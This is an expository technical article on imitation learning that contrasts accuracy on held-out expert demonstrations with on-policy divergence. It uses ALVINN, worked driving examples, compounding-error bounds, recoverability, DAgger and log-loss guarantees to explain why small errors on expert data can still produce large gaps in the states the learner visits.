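# On-Policy Divergence and Accuracy on Expert Data as Measures of Imitation Learning

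## Imitation learning and the two ways to score it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner, learns to act from examples supplied by an expert. The expert may be a human driver, a control program or a larger model. Engineers have used the method for robot arms, helicopters, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. The standard way to train a language model, by having it predict the next word of human text, fits the same description. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the usual reason for choosing imitation learning, which is that showing a robot how to grasp something is simple, while writing down a reward that produces grasping can be hard.

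An engineer can score a trained learner in two ways. The first is to show it situations from the expert's recordings and count how often it picks the expert's action. The second is to let it act and compare the situations it gets into with those the expert gets into. The first score is easy to compute, and in much of machine learning its equivalent is enough. But in imitation learning, a low prediction error does not guarantee that the learner will finish the task, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends testing the learner on complete runs of the task as well as measuring its prediction error.

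### A network that learned to steer

The oldest standard example of imitation learning is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van along roads. At each step, the network received a coarse image of the road ahead, the *state*, and output a steering direction, the *action*. (Strictly, the image is an observation, since it leaves out much of the world, but writers on imitation often use one word for both.) The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions. It may pick one action for each state or give probabilities over several.

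In driving, unlike in labelling photographs, each action affects the next state. If the car steers left, the next image shows the road from further left. A *rollout* is a run in which a policy acts and its actions affect the states that follow. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps in a rollout. A later version of ALVINN processed 25 images per second, so one minute of driving had a horizon of 1,500. A *demonstration* is a recorded rollout of the expert that pairs each state with the action the expert took there.

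Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained a network on 1,200 artificial road images. The program that drew them also supplied the correct steering direction for each, as he was not yet using a human driver. He scored the network both ways. On new artificial images, its answer fell within two positions of the correct one, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. He then let it drive along a simulated road, a test he called "more informative", and it covered several miles without leaving the road. The network also steered a real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Nobody could have predicted either driving result from the 90% figure. About one answer in ten was off by more than two positions, and whether such errors take the vehicle off the road or only make it wobble depends on where they occur and whether the next few answers correct them.

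The human expert arrived with the next version. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, had a person drive the van for about five minutes while the network trained, with the live camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target. This is *behavior cloning*: treat the demonstrations as labelled examples and fit the policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. With $n$ demonstrations, and a set $\Pi$ of policies that the network can represent, the learner is

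$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ell\big(\pi(s_h^i),\,a_h^i\big)$$

where $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and the expert's action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. The loss $\ell$ is the charge for a wrong prediction: 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one in the simplest case, the squared difference for steering angles, and for language models the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's choice.

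A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recording has no images taken from the edge and no steering labels that show how to get back. Pomerleau had foreseen this in 1989, when he wrote that a network learning from a human would also need examples of recovery from mistakes. The artificial images had avoided the problem because the program that drew them varied the vehicle's position relative to the road centre, so many of them required a turn back towards the centre. With a human driving, he had to add such cases himself. He shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course, and adjusted the steering label to match.

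Statisticians call this kind of mismatch *covariate shift*. The inputs a model meets in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs, while the right answer for each input stays the same. Often the change comes from outside, as when a classifier trained on summer photographs is used on winter ones. In imitation learning, the learner itself causes the change. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this feedback-driven covariate shift, because the learner's past actions shape its later inputs, and they credit Pomerleau with first observing it. An expert driver would know what to do on the verge of the road, but the recordings contain no examples of this because he never ended up there.

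### Who supplies the states

Both scores need a way to write down where a policy goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let $d_\pi^t$ stand for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every action up to then. The average over the horizon is the policy's *state distribution*:

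$$d_\pi=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}d_\pi^t$$

For a driving policy, $d_\pi$ is the share of its time that the van spends at each position on or off the road. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner. *Expert-data error* is the learner's expected loss, measured against the expert's action, in states that come from the expert's distribution:

$$\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\big]$$

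When $\ell$ counts wrong actions, *expert-data accuracy* (some writers call it off-policy accuracy) is $1-\varepsilon$. To estimate it, an engineer keeps some demonstrations out of training, the *hold-out*, and averages the loss over them. *On-policy divergence* is a distance $D$ between two state distributions:

$$\Delta=D\big(d_{\pi^*},\,d_{\hat\pi}\big)$$

Expert-data error is measured only on states from the expert, so the learner's choice in one state has no effect on which state it is tested on next. On-policy divergence compares the expert's states with those the learner reaches through its own actions. The formula for $\Delta$ contains no actions, so a learner could choose differently from the expert at many steps and still have a divergence of zero, provided it visited the same states equally often.

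Some authors include actions by comparing state-action pairs or whole trajectories, which are the full sequences of states and actions. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, say that people care about how similar the trajectories are. But they compare state-action pairs averaged over time instead, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon and an accurate estimate would need far too many samples. They prove that the divergence between these averages is never larger than the divergence between trajectories. Two policies can therefore have similar averages and still do things in a different order.

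On a physical machine, running a policy takes much more work than scoring its predictions on expert data. Nobody has an exact model of the world in which the learner acts, so, as Ross and colleagues note, the only way to learn its state distribution is to run it and take samples. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, computed prediction scores and ran rollouts for a small robot arm that picks up a ball. Scoring one trained model on 25 held-out demonstrations took between about three minutes and just under an hour on a workstation, depending on the type of model. Each rollout took minutes of a person's attention and a manual reset, and he analysed 930 rollouts for 82 saved models, about eleven per model. The same 25 demonstrations were used to score every model, whereas a rollout is evidence only about the policy that produced it. In a simulator, or for a language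 model that writes text, a rollout takes only computation, so there is much less reason to skip it.

### Three distances on one example

Several measures can serve as $D$. Suppose a van is always either *centred* or *drifted*. The expert spends 90% of its steps centred and 10% drifted, while the learner spends 60% centred and 40% drifted. Let $p$ be the expert's probabilities and $q$ the learner's.

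*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here the event is "drifted", and the difference is $0.4-0.1=0.3$. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the state probabilities gives the same number. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If each state earns a reward between 0 and 1, the expert's and the learner's average rewards per step can differ by at most the total variation.

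*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, over the states one policy visits, of the logarithm of each state's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the other. Averaged over the expert's states, it is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx 0.23$, and averaged over the learner's, it is about 0.31. KL divergence has no upper limit.

*Hellinger distance* compares square roots of probabilities. Its square is $(\sqrt{0.9}-\sqrt{0.6})^2+(\sqrt{0.1}-\sqrt{0.4})^2\approx 0.13$, so the distance is about 0.36. The distance is the same in both directions. Foster and colleagues define the square this way, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Others halve it, which gives 0.065 here and a range from 0 to 1, so a reader comparing bounds from two papers should check which convention each one uses.

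| Measure | Formula | Expert 90/10, learner 60/40 | Expert 100/0, learner 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| KL, expert to learner | $\sum p\ln(p/q)$ | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| KL, learner to expert | $\sum q\ln(q/p)$ | 0.31 | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | $\sum(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column pairs ALVINN's human driver, who never drifts, with a learner that drifts one step in ten. KL from learner to expert is infinite, because the learner visits a state to which the expert gives no probability. KL from expert to learner barely changes. Ke and colleagues explain that the expert-to-learner direction heavily penalizes the learner for missing places where the expert goes, but does not explicitly penalize it for going where the expert never does. They also show that behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the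 most common way to train an imitator, minimizes the expert-to-learner KL between trajectories, which is the direction that penalizes straying less.

All of these measures break down for exact positions on a continuous scale. If the expert always drives one precise line and the learner always drives one centimetre to the left of it, the two never share a state. Total variation is then 1, its maximum, just as it would be if the learner had driven into a river. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, raise the matching objection about actions: when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuous range, no learner can be expected to match it closely in total variation or Hellinger distance. Work on control therefore tends to measure physical distance. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the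 expected *imitation gap*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\ \max_{1\le k\le H}\ \big\lVert x_k(\xi,\hat\pi)-x_k(\xi,\pi^*)\big\rVert$$

in which learner and expert start from the same point $\xi$, and $x_k$ is the state that each has reached at step $k$. The largest separation along the way is what counts, averaged over starting points. On this measure a centimetre stays a centimetre.

### One name for several quantities

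Two other quantities sit close to on-policy divergence. *On-policy action disagreement* is how often the expert, asked in states that the learner reached, would have acted differently:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\big]$$

This is the formula for expert-data error with the learner's state distribution in place of the expert's. It usually takes the most resources of any of the scores to measure, since it requires rollouts and an expert available to query. Spencer and colleagues point out that the expert's job is hard for a person, who must give quick control commands without feeling their effect on the machine. The *return gap* is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward over the horizon.

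These measures can give very different values for the same learner. In a 100-step drive, the expert always turns right at a fork at step 10. The learner turns left and from then on drives exactly as the expert would on that road. Action disagreement is one step in 100, and so is expert-data error. But the two share no position from step 11 on, so the total variation between their state distributions is 0.90. The return gap depends on the reward: it is zero if only reaching the town matters and both roads do so equally well, and 90 points if each step on the planned route earns a point.

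Writers use "compounding error" for several different quantities. Ross and colleagues use it for the number of mistakes, which can reach $H^2\varepsilon$ when a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states acts on its own. Simchowitz and colleagues mean that the learner's trajectories end up much further from the expert's than the error on expert data would suggest. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) use it for lost reward in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses "error compounding" only for the factor of $H^2$ in the return gap. A "quadratic" result and an "exponential" one may therefore measure different things, such as a count of mistakes and a distance. In the special case that Spencer and colleagues use, where a step costs 1 if the learner disagrees with the expert and 0 otherwise, the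 return gap is $H$ times the on-policy action disagreement.

None of these scores measures whether the expert was worth copying. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that a perfect copy of flawed demonstrations repeats the flaws. The learner can also earn a higher return than the expert, which makes the return gap negative.

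The term "off-policy" has another use in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward. There, *off-policy evaluation* means using data collected by one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn, often by giving more weight to runs that the second policy would have been more likely to produce. Expert-data accuracy also uses another policy's data, but it measures agreement with the expert. It doesn't involve reward or estimate what would have happened if the learner had chosen the actions.

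## How small errors on expert data become a large gap in the states visited

A learner that picks the wrong action in 1% of the expert's states may spend 1%, a third, or nearly all of its own time off course, depending on where the mistakes occur and what happens after them. The error on expert data gives only an upper limit on the divergence, and that limit grows with the length of the rollout.

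### From wrong actions to different states

Suppose the expert always picks the same action in the same state, and the loss counts wrong actions. Suppose also that at every step the learner errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on states drawn from the expert's distribution. How far apart can the learner's and the expert's state distributions be at step $t$?

Suppose the expert and the learner drive in two copies of the same world, with the same starting state and the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. The copies stay identical at least until the learner first chooses a different action from the expert. Up to and including that step, the learner is in the expert's states, where its error probability is at most $\varepsilon$.

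At step 1 no action has yet had an effect, so the distance is zero. By step 2 there has been one chance to disagree, and by step $t$ there have been $t-1$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent (the *union bound*). Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(d^t_{\pi^*},\,d^t_{\hat\pi}\big)\ \le\ \Pr[\text{a disagreement before step } t]\ \le\ (t-1)\,\varepsilon$$

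where TV is total variation. The first inequality holds because an event can be likelier in one copy than in the other only on account of runs in which the copies have separated. Averaging over the horizon gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(d_{\pi^*},\,d_{\hat\pi}\big)\ \le\ \frac{(H-1)\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

With 100 steps and an error of 1%, the state distributions can differ by up to 0.99 at the last step and by up to 0.495 on average. The derivation assumes that a rollout never returns to the expert's states after the first disagreement, so the true distance is smaller if the learner's later actions bring it back.

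A hold-out score is an average over all steps, and the errors behind it may be bunched at the start. The sum of the error probabilities before step $t$ can then be as large as $H\varepsilon$, even when $t = 2$. An average error of $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees only a distance of at most $H\varepsilon$, because the limit of $(t-1)\varepsilon$ requires an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step.

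### From different states to lost reward

Suppose now that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, turn the same union bound into a limit on the return gap by sorting the expert's trajectories. Where the learner would agree with the expert at every step, the trajectory is just as likely under either policy and earns the same reward. Trajectories with at least one disagreement make up at most a fraction $H\varepsilon$ of the expert's runs, and none of them can earn more than $H$. The learner therefore loses at most $H\varepsilon\times H$. Since it can never lose more than the whole reward,

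$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \min\big(H,\ \varepsilon H^2\big)$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic growth in the horizon. In ordinary supervised learning, a classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ makes about $H\varepsilon$ mistakes on $H$ examples. One factor of $H$ in the quadratic bound is the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps over which a mistake can keep reducing reward.

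On long tasks, the error rate must be very low for the bound to guarantee good performance. Guaranteeing a loss of less than one step's reward over a minute of ALVINN's driving, or 1,500 steps, would require an error rate below one in 2.25 million. At that rate, even 25 hours of held-out driving would contain only about one error.

When the expert acts at random, the bound on the gap depends on how $\varepsilon$ is defined. If $\varepsilon$ is the total variation between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that the gap is again at most of order $\varepsilon H^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is instead how often a deterministic learner fails to match the expert's actual choice, Syed and Schapire prove a weaker bound of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2$, so halving the bound requires cutting the error to a quarter. For an expert close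 to the best possible policy, they also prove a bound of $4\varepsilon H^3$ plus the expert's shortfall from that policy. The first term shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but has an extra factor of $H$.

### An example that reaches the limit

A bound may be far above anything that can happen. Ross and Bagnell ruled this out with a small example, in which the learner has an expert-data error of $\varepsilon$ and, as Ross and colleagues report, an expected total *cost* of

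$$J_c(\hat\pi)=(1-\varepsilon H)\,J_c(\pi^*)+\varepsilon H^2$$

Here $J_c$ is the counterpart of return when each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the formula, the learner incurs the same cost as the expert with probability $1-\varepsilon H$, and the maximum cost at all $H$ steps with probability $\varepsilon H$. If the expert has zero cost, the gap is exactly $\varepsilon H^2$.

A fork in the road at the first step produces the same arithmetic. The expert passes the fork once in each run of $H$ steps, so a learner that errs nowhere else can choose wrongly there with probability $\varepsilon H$ and still have an average error of $\varepsilon$. If the wrong road is a dead end where every step earns no points, including the step that led there, then with $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ the learner takes it in one run out of ten and loses 100 points each time. The average loss is 10 points,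 or $\varepsilon H^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner takes the dead end in every run. Its accuracy on expert data is still 99%, because it chooses correctly in the other 99 states of each recording, which it never reaches in its own runs.

Mistakes can also accumulate without a fork. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, and at test time it receives its own last output. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ items is

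$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

For 100 items and a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 28.7 mistakes, compared with one if errors were independent. The formula applies to a sequence built from two symbols, where one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it.

### A ditch and a shoulder

Both examples show how bad the outcome can get at a given error rate. A 100-step drive along a straight lane shows what determines the outcome in practice. Each step in the lane earns one point and each step off the road earns nothing. The expert never leaves the lane. At each step in the lane, the learner steers out of it with probability 0.01, so its expert-data accuracy is 99%.

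On the first road, a deep ditch runs along the lane. A car that enters it stays there, whatever anyone does with the steering wheel. The chance that the learner is still in the lane at step $t$ is $0.99^{t-1}$, so the expected number of steps in the ditch is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{\,t-1}\big)\approx 36.6$$

The expert is never in the ditch, so the total variation distance between the two averaged state distributions equals the share of time the learner spends there, which is 0.366.

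The second road has a paved shoulder instead of the ditch. With the same policy, the learner steers out of the lane just as often, but from the shoulder it steers straight back, as the expert would, and is in the lane again one step later. It spends about one step per drive on the shoulder, so its state distribution differs from the expert's by about 0.01. Held-out expert data could not distinguish the two cases, because the recordings contain neither the ditch nor the shoulder.

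The ditch example also shows quadratic growth giving way to linear growth as drives get longer. A 10-step drive spends an average of 0.44 steps in the ditch. For a 100-step drive, the average is more than 80 times as large, close to the factor of 100 that squaring would give. For a 1,000-step drive, it is 900 steps, only about 25 times the average for 100 steps, because almost every drive that long ends up in the ditch early and the loss can then grow only in proportion to the length. A learner can therefore look much safer on a short test drive than it would be on a long one.

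### Recoverability

*Recoverability* is the property that differs between the two roads. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards if a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert chooses every action after that. Ross and colleagues use the smallest number $u$ for which

$$Q^*_t\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)-Q^*_t(s,a)\ \le\ u$$

for every action $a$, at every step $t$ and in every state $s$ that the learner can reach at that step. In words, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small $u$ means that the task is easy to recover in. Li and Zhang, in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, write it as $\mu$ and require the limit in all states.

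By the ditch, a wrong action at the first step loses the remaining 99 points even if the expert drives from then on, so $u=99$. On the shoulder it loses one point, so $u=1$. Ross and colleagues show that $u$ does not grow with the horizon if the expert gets back to its usual states within a few steps. If the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a tenth at each step under the expert's control, $u$ is on the order of 10, however long the task. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, similarly suggests treating $H$ in the quadratic bound as the time over which any one mistake can propagate, which may be far shorter than the number of decisions in a run.

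A small $u$ alone does not protect a learner, because $u$ is defined with the expert in control after the mistake, while in a real rollout the learner stays in control. Suppose that on the road with the shoulder, the learner has no examples of what to do once it is on the shoulder, so it drives straight on and never returns to the lane. It again spends 36.6 steps off the road, although the expert could have returned in one.

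| | Ditch | Shoulder, learner steers back | Shoulder, learner drives straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-data accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Steps off the road per drive | 36.6 | 1.0 | 36.6 |
| Total variation, averaged over the drive | 0.366 | 0.01 | 0.366 |
| Disagreements with the expert per drive | 0.6 | 1.0 | 37.2 |
| Recoverability $u$ | 99 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row counts the steps in the learner's own rollouts at which the expert would have acted differently. The learner that ends up in the ditch has the fewest disagreements because it can make only one fatal mistake per drive. Once in the ditch, it steers towards the road as the expert would, but the steering has no effect. The learner that drives along the shoulder disagrees with the expert at every step it spends there. The two learners' state distributions differ from the expert's by the same amount. Better steering after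 leaving the road would not help the first learner, but the second needs only to learn how to get back.

### Counting mistakes in the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues prove a bound that includes both the number of disagreements and their cost. Write $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$ for the on-policy action disagreement, as a fraction of steps. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ u\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$$

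The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let $\pi^{(k)}$ be the policy that follows the learner for the first $k$ steps and the expert for the rest, so $\pi^{(0)}$ is the expert and $\pi^{(H)}$ is the learner. Going from $k-1$ to $k$ changes only which policy acts at step $k$, in a state the learner reached. The return stays the same if the learner agrees with the expert there, and otherwise falls by at most $u$, because the expert controls every later step. The total drop over all $H$ changes is therefore at most $u$ times the expected number of disagreements, which is $H\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$.

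For the learner that steers back from the shoulder, the bound and the actual loss are both about 1 point. For the learner that drives on along the shoulder, the bound is 37.2 and the loss is 36.6. By the ditch, the bound is about 63 and the loss is 36.6. The bound is looser there because it counts every mistake as 99 points lost, while a mistake near the end of the drive loses far fewer.

None of this allows an engineer to put the hold-out error in place of $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$. A disagreement is an event like any other, so its probability under the learner's state distribution can exceed its probability under the expert's by as much as the total variation between them. If the learner errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step on expert data,

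$$\varepsilon_{\text{on}}\ \le\ \varepsilon+\frac{(H-1)\,\varepsilon}{2}=\frac{(H+1)\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

and putting this into the bound brings back the factor of $H^2$, even when $u=1$. In the example, an expert-data error of 0.01 allows an on-policy disagreement of up to 0.505, and the learner that drives along the shoulder reaches 0.372.

Bagnell describes a real case of this kind, in which a learner steered a car in a racing game from screen images. Its hold-out error was close to its training error, so overfitting was an unlikely explanation, and a linear predictor was adequate for the task. But the car left the track three or four times per lap, and adding more recordings of the expert did not fix the problem. As with ALVINN, the recordings hardly covered the edge of the road, so small errors led to more errors.

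### Why DAgger's guarantee contains the recoverability

To make $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$ small, an algorithm needs the expert's answers in the states that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues built DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect them. In each round, the current learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner visited, and the next learner trains on all the data collected so far.

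Their guarantee starts from a property of certain training methods known as *no regret*. Over many rounds, the average loss of the successive policies comes close to the loss that the best single policy would have had on the same data. Call that best loss $\varepsilon_N$, where $N$ is the number of rounds. In DAgger, the states in each round come from that round's own policy, so each policy's loss is its on-policy disagreement, or an upper limit on it. If the average is close to $\varepsilon_N$, at least one policy in the series has an on-policy disagreement no higher than about $\varepsilon_N$. Combined with the bound above, this gives, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$,

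$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ u\,H\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the horizon. DAgger trains for agreement and receives no information about reward. Its data can limit the number of disagreements to about $H\varepsilon_N$, but what each one costs depends on the task, and $u$ is the only limit on that cost.

On the shoulder road, a policy that matches the expert in 99% of cases both in the lane and on the shoulder would lose at most about 1 point plus the constant term. On the road beside the ditch, $u$ is nearly $H$, and the guarantee is again of order $H^2\varepsilon_N$. Expert labels for states in the ditch do not help the learner there, and only making fewer mistakes in the lane would. In the racing game, mistakes near the edge could still be corrected. Bagnell reports that, with the same number of expert labels, DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly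 zero per lap.

The guarantee depends on conditions that a hold-out score does not measure. One is that $\varepsilon_N$ must be small. It can be large if no policy that the network can represent handles both the lane and the shoulder well, but this part of the error is zero if the set of policies contains the expert (*realizability*). The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point. A count of wrong actions isn't convex. In a task that Li and Zhang construct to show why this matters, any learner that picks one policy from a given set in each round has a loss of at least $(H-1)/H$ every time, although one fixed policy from the set would have averaged at most one half on the same data. They restore the guarantee with policies that randomly choose, at each step, which member of the set to follow.

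### Why no algorithm avoids the quadratic factor in general

Ross and Bagnell's example shows what happens to a learner with a given error rate, but not whether a learner trained on that task would have such an error rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that behavior cloning matches the expert's return exactly on this task after a single demonstration. The example therefore leaves open the possibility that a better algorithm could avoid the factor of $H^2$ on every task.

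In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Nived Rajaraman and three co-authors prove that none can without further assumptions. For any algorithm that learns from $N$ demonstrations in a world with $|S|$ states, there is a task and a deterministic expert for which the expected return gap is at least of order

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

The reason is that the demonstrations miss some states, and every algorithm has to guess there because the data contain no evidence about what the expert would do or where each action leads. If the expert visits some state at a given step with probability $1/N$, the chance that none of the $N$ demonstrations includes it is about 37%. With many such rare states, the probability of landing in a missing one is of order $|S|/N$ at each step.

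*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains how the guesses add up. The probability that the learner has guessed wrongly by step $t$ is about $|S|t/N$. In the worst-case task, a wrong guess loses the learner a point at every later step. Summing $|S|t/N$ over all steps up to $H$ gives an expected loss of order $|S|H^2/N$.

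Behavior cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. Its expected error on expert data is at most of order $|S|/N$, and multiplying by $H^2$ gives the same expression as the lower limit. In the worst case, its quadratic loss therefore comes from missing information, and using the same demonstrations more effectively would not remove it. Keeping the gap constant while the horizon doubles would require four times as many demonstrations.

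The limit holds even if the learner can act for itself and query the expert during the $N$ runs, as DAgger does. Some states remain unvisited after those runs, and the next rollout may land in one. This does not contradict DAgger's guarantee, because the theorem does not restrict how large $u$ can be. When one mistake can lose a number of points proportional to $H$, the bound of $uH\varepsilon_N$ is also quadratic in $H$. Access to the expert can help greatly on tasks that allow recovery, but this is not guaranteed for every task. Foster and colleagues avoid the quadratic factor by analysing behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss under extra assumptions about the policies and the rewards.

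The bound on the return gap grows more slowly with the horizon when the learner knows the *dynamics*, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. An algorithm called MIMIC-MD copies the expert in the states that the demonstrations cover. In other states, it uses the dynamics to choose actions that bring the learner's state distribution close to the one estimated from the demonstrations. In effect, it trains directly to reduce on-policy divergence where it has no action to copy. Its return gap is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, so doubling the horizon requires about 2.8 times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound, instead of four times as many.

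Rajaraman and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a car that has left the road. A learner that knows how the car responds can plan a way back without having seen the expert do so, and one mistake no longer makes all later steps bad. The learner can get this knowledge from an accurate simulator but not from a set of recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that the exponent of 3/2 is the best possible in general for tasks with three or more states.

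The same work finds that the gap can shrink further if the expert is known to be optimal for the true reward. For tasks with three states and a reward only at the last step, an algorithm that uses both the dynamics and this assumption has a gap of order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the horizon. If the dynamics are unknown, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case.

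## What a low loss on expert data guarantees about rollouts

The bounds of order $\varepsilon H^2$ start from an error rate per step and allow for the worst arrangement of those errors. Foster and colleagues instead start from the logarithmic loss summed over a whole demonstration and, for a deterministic expert, obtain a guarantee that need not get worse as the horizon grows. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, as in most robots, a learner's error in its own rollouts can be exponentially larger than its error on expert data. Which of these two results matters for a given learner depends on the loss and on whether the actions come from a finite set or a continuous range.

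### Log loss and whole trajectories

Under a policy $\pi$, a trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ has probability

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$$

where the factors $P$ describe the world. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums, and only the terms $\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$ depend on the policy. The policy with the lowest total log loss is therefore the one in $\Pi$ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Statisticians call this *maximum likelihood*, and they have standard results on how fast it converges. If $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert, then after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

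$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)\ \le\ \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the set. The left side compares the learner's own trajectories with the expert's, so it is a form of on-policy divergence, although nobody has run the learner. The horizon does not appear on the right.

Let $R$ be the largest total reward that a run can earn, with zero as the smallest. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that

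$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 4R\,D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)$$

A similar bound with total variation in place of $D_H^2$ follows directly from the definition, but it is much weaker when data are plentiful, because the squared Hellinger distance shrinks as $1/n$ while total variation may shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. With a million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 demonstrations, total variation could still be 0.018, while four times the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0013.

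### One disagreement anywhere in the run

The proof counts the runs that contain at least one disagreement instead of counting disagreements. Let one policy act, and at every state along the way draw an action from the other policy too, without carrying it out. Write $\rho$ for the probability that the two actions differ at least once. The probability that they never differ is

$$1-\rho=\sum_{\tau}P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)\,\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$$

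Swapping $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ leaves the sum unchanged, so $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. Both policies are in the same state until they first disagree, and later steps can't change the fact that they disagreed.

In the lane example, the learner steers out of the lane with probability 0.01 at each step, so over 100 steps $\rho$ is $1-0.99^{100}=0.634$. This value is the same in the expert's rollouts as in the learner's, and the same whether the lane runs beside the ditch or the shoulder. The expected number of disagreements differs across these cases.

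A run without a disagreement earns the same reward under either policy, and any other run loses at most $R$, so the return gap is at most $R\rho$. For a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is at most $4D_H^2$, which completes the proof. The earlier analyses counted errors in the expert's states and then picked up a factor of $H$ in moving to the learner's states, which this proof avoids. On the 100-point drive, the learner loses 36.6 points in the ditch and 1.0 on the shoulder, while the limit is $R\rho=63.4$ points in both cases.

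An engineer can also read a limit directly from the hold-out. With a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is the average over expert runs of $1-\prod_h\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$. Since $1-x\le-\ln x$, it follows that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ R\rho\ \le\ R\,L,\qquad L=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ln\frac{1}{\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}$$

where $L$ is the expected log loss added up over a demonstration. If the loss averages 0.0002 per step and a run has 500 steps, $L$ is 0.1 and the learner loses at most a tenth of $R$. In the lane example $L$ is about 1.005, so the bound is useless there.

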